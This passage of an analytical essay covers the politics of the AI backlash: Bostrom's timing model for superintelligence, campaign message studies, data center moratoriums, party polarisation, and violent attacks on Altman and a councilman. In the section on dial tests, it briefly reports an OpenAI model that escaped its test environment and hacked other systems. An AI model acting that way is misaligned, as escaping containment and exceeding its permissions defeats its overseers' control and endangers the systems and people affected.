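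Some of these losses would be temporary. The essay mentions school districts that banned AI tools and later reversed the bans. A child can't get back a year spent without a good tutor, but a school board can reverse a ban much faster than countries have corrected their mistakes over nuclear power or Golden Rice. The essay also treats people's complaints as legitimate, and recommends that developers publish independent audits and show clear improvements in everyday life. Unpopular companies have more reason to do these things, so moderate hostility might help bring about the essay's remedies.

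The stakes of slowing AI are higher in medicine, though people who want a slowdown sometimes write as if society would give up only a cleverer chatbot. If AI could do the work of the best medical researchers, each disease might get a thousand times as much research effort, and a cure that would otherwise have arrived in 2200 might arrive in the 2040s. More research wouldn't speed up everything. Scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, but testing, making and distributing them took much longer. Many people also die of curable diseases because they can't pay for treatment, and better research wouldn't change that.

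In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case that waiting is harmful. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* had persuaded many people to fear AI, so the paper surprised some of his admirers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without treatment and is considering an operation that might also kill them.

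Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch went well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases people's life expectancy when

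(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure assumes that waiting is not an option. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research continues. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a successful launch. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. If a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a person would lose about 2.5 percent of the 80 percent chance of success, or 2 percentage points, by waiting a year. If safety research removed a third of the remaining risk every year, the best time to launch would be after about three years, when the risk had fallen to 6 percent.

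Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favors moving quickly to build a very capable system, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. On this view, a long halt now would be the wrong kind of delay, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

However, assuming a constant death rate overstates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. If 0.8 percent of people, rather than 2.5 percent, lose their chance at a much longer life during a one-year wait, the wait in the example is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

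The choice of whom to count matters far more. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, and notes that the risk of extinction becomes a central concern for anyone who also counts future generations. His comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for racing ahead "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

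Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky responds to people who say that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed. He says we don't have to choose between taking the benefits now and never having them. Researchers can continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and AI built for narrow purposes can help them. He also suggests preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime so that later medicine might revive them, though nobody has shown that revival is possible.

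Yudkowsky is right that much of medicine can advance without more capable general models, and rentosertib reached a Phase 3 trial without them. But his claim that rushing would kill the people it was meant to save assumes that disaster is nearly certain, so it will not persuade someone who puts the risk at 5 percent. Allowing medical AI while stopping the rest may also be hard, because a general model that becomes better at reasoning may also become better at chemistry. Narrow systems can be dangerous too. One that modeled viral genomes as well as chatbots model language might help someone start a pandemic.

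Bostrom and Yudkowsky would disagree less if narrow AI could cure many diseases. Fewer people would then die because of a delay, so the best delay under Bostrom's own model would be longer. If only the most capable systems could find the cures, a moratorium on frontier development would cause far more deaths than the 2 million a year in the invented example.

### Would a backlash stop the dangerous part?

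The public has the most control over AI where it is least dangerous, such as in schools and clinics, so a backlash might take away many of AI's benefits and leave most of the danger.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, reports in *AI populism's warning shots* that her friends in the AI industry think data center moratoriums are foolish because companies will build in other countries, or in space. Sun thinks her friends are probably right about the details, but adds that most people don't know anyone at an AI company and have no real influence over the technology, so they use whatever leverage they can find. Her point helps explain why residents oppose data centers, but it gives less reason to think their opposition will make AI safer.

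The campaign strategist Chris Rose (2026), in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, thinks data centers are the right target. He wrote in September, soon after leaders of AI companies began calling for a pause. Rose describes Dario Amodei's proposals as voluntary, full of vague caveats, and left to the companies to decide on. A halt to data center construction would give governments time to write rules, whatever the companies chose to do.

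Rose has a point, because officials can see a building more easily than what a company is doing inside it. But a halt to construction would leave existing computers running, and the local moratoriums passed so far have delayed few projects. A company short of computing power might also raise prices for hospitals and schools before it stopped training its next model. To limit frontier development reliably, a government would probably have to regulate the training itself.

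A campaign about a smaller harm can lead to rules like that. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to "the negative effects of online content". Her father's campaign began with what Instagram had shown her, and it helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than one platform. Britain has since extended the act to AI chatbots.

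The entrepreneur admits that the step from such laws to controlling frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot is safe for children may have neither the power nor the staff to inspect a laboratory. Still, child safety and frontier safety both need testing, incident reports and independent audits. In July 2026, according to the same post, Illinois almost unanimously adopted a law requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers. Audits could give officials evidence they would need before ordering a company to stop training a model, though audits alone don't stop the training.

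### Campaigns that test what alarms people

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng criticizes organizations that test messages on the public to find out which ones will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely believe AI could cause human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by a British group in which warnings of extinction mostly failed, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better. He says messages about jobs and children also moved people to act.

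Ng doesn't name the study, but he is probably describing one published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements. The forum post about extinction messages gives the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing the participants were to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the convenient results.

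Environmental harm scored 100 on the study's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These are scores, not percentages of people, so 100 doesn't mean that everyone who read about the environment was ready to protest. Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes little effort. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

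Ng's remark about children fits another study better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children moved them most and those about extinction least. They suggest extinction ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. The most effective message differed between the two studies, perhaps because they offered different choices, but extinction came last in both.

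Ng is right about the purpose of the Social Change Lab study. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab promised evidence that safety campaigners could use immediately and advice for at least two large advocacy groups. But finding out which real harms people care about isn't in itself deceptive. Companies do similar research to defend AI. In *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK*, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) surveyed 2,004 British adults for the consultancy Teneo and used a randomized trial to see which arguments changed their attitudes.

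The more serious problem is that campaigners may use arguments they don't believe. Ng thinks data centers do much less environmental harm than the public believes, and that some companies blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring during the pandemic. Many people who fear AI agree with him about data centers' water and electricity use. Someone worried about AI-assisted pandemics may be uncomfortable when an ally says that chatbots are draining rivers, but still welcome the ally's vote.

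Political movements usually include people who want the same thing for different reasons, and nobody has to repeat a claim they think is false. But staying silent about such a claim has a drawback, because lawmakers tend to write rules that address the complaints they hear. If voters complain about water, a legislature may require data centers to recycle it, and a laboratory that complies can still train any model it wants. Exaggeration is also easy for the industry to rebut, and once people learn that one alarming claim was wrong, they may stop listening to the others.

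Warning people about extinction from AI doesn't seem to distract them from its present harms, so campaigners may not have to choose between the two. In experiments described by the University of Zurich, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination, and others about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but these readers still worried more about present problems. The experiments don't show that someone who joins a campaign over electricity bills will later care about extinction.

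### Promises and party loyalties

A backlash can also fail if companies' promises calm the public before anyone has made those promises binding. The short delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were real, but the companies chose when to begin them and can choose when to end them. Rose wants governments to use such offers as an opportunity to regulate. That is probably the best use of them, because a company would find it awkward to fight a law that requires what it has already promised.

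Party politics could do more lasting damage if one party makes AI safety its cause and the other turns against it, as happened with American climate policy. The danger is greater now that a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Democrats could please their voters by campaigning for strict AI rules and still fall well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

Most of the evidence so far suggests that voters haven't divided firmly along political lines. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in which people's politics had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern about AI. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI's risks to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings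 from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a message that worked with all four groups. The message began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with possible catastrophes.

Focus groups are small, and participants in these sessions heard the message without a party leader telling them to reject it. The dial tests show that a message with broad appeal exists, but not that its appeal would last through a presidential campaign.

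People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to seek broad public support. According to Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would take up everyone's complaints and drop extinction from its demands. He also thinks it could squander the respect experts now have. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the law contains.

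McCoy seems to be right about Congress, given how prominent AI became in 2026. The movement's numbers also support him. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, about 300 people attended the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. But Leicht's worry applies to that kind of success, because the petition kept a building out of the town without requiring any laboratory to test a model.

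Another concern, from Sun's account of AI populism, is that politicians can use AI to justify whatever they already wanted, because nobody knows how far or how fast the technology will advance. Her examples include the left's push for a billionaire tax and the Pentagon's push for more government control over private companies. Some of these policies may be good, but a politician who wins one can claim to have dealt with AI, and voters may then stop asking for anything else.

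### Violence

Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, he had written about AI and "our impending extinction". Newsday (2026) reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson.

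Earlier that month, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a local councilman in Indiana who had approved a data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Two days after the first attack on Altman's home, two more people reportedly shot at it. Police arrested and then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reports that they had no connection to the first suspect.

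It would be unfair to blame the attack on Altman on warnings about extinction, since many people have read the same warnings and hardly any have attacked anyone. The suspect's lawyer said he had been having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him too severely, according to AP's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

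Even a few attacks could badly harm the cause the attackers claim to support. Companies could use them to portray peaceful critics as dangerous, and laboratories would have a good excuse to tell the public less about their work. The shots at Gibson's home are especially damaging because AI's opponents have had the most success in local government. An official who fears residents may vote the way residents want for a while, but other officials may hold fewer open meetings, and some capable people may decide not to run.

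Transformer argues that a broad movement would make violence less likely, noting that the climate movement grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but one movement is weak evidence, and people who think they have only a few years to prevent extinction may be less patient than people who worry about the climate in 2100. A larger movement would also contain more people its leaders don't know.

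Sun thinks writers on AI safety should have expected their work, especially its more inflammatory language, to lead to something like the attacks, though she doesn't blame them. Some groups have tried to control that language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the companies shut down. People who expect extinction can't honestly leave it out, but they can describe the danger without calling for arson or treating every AI researcher as a murderer.

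Sun expects more unrest unless there is a "grand bargain" that addresses people's main fears and shares AI's gains, though she admits she doesn't know what it would look like. Such a bargain might well calm people angry about jobs and billionaires, but by itself it would do nothing to make a superintelligent system safe. If it included money for displaced workers but no limits on frontier development, the people who most fear AI would lose many allies before getting the rules they wanted.
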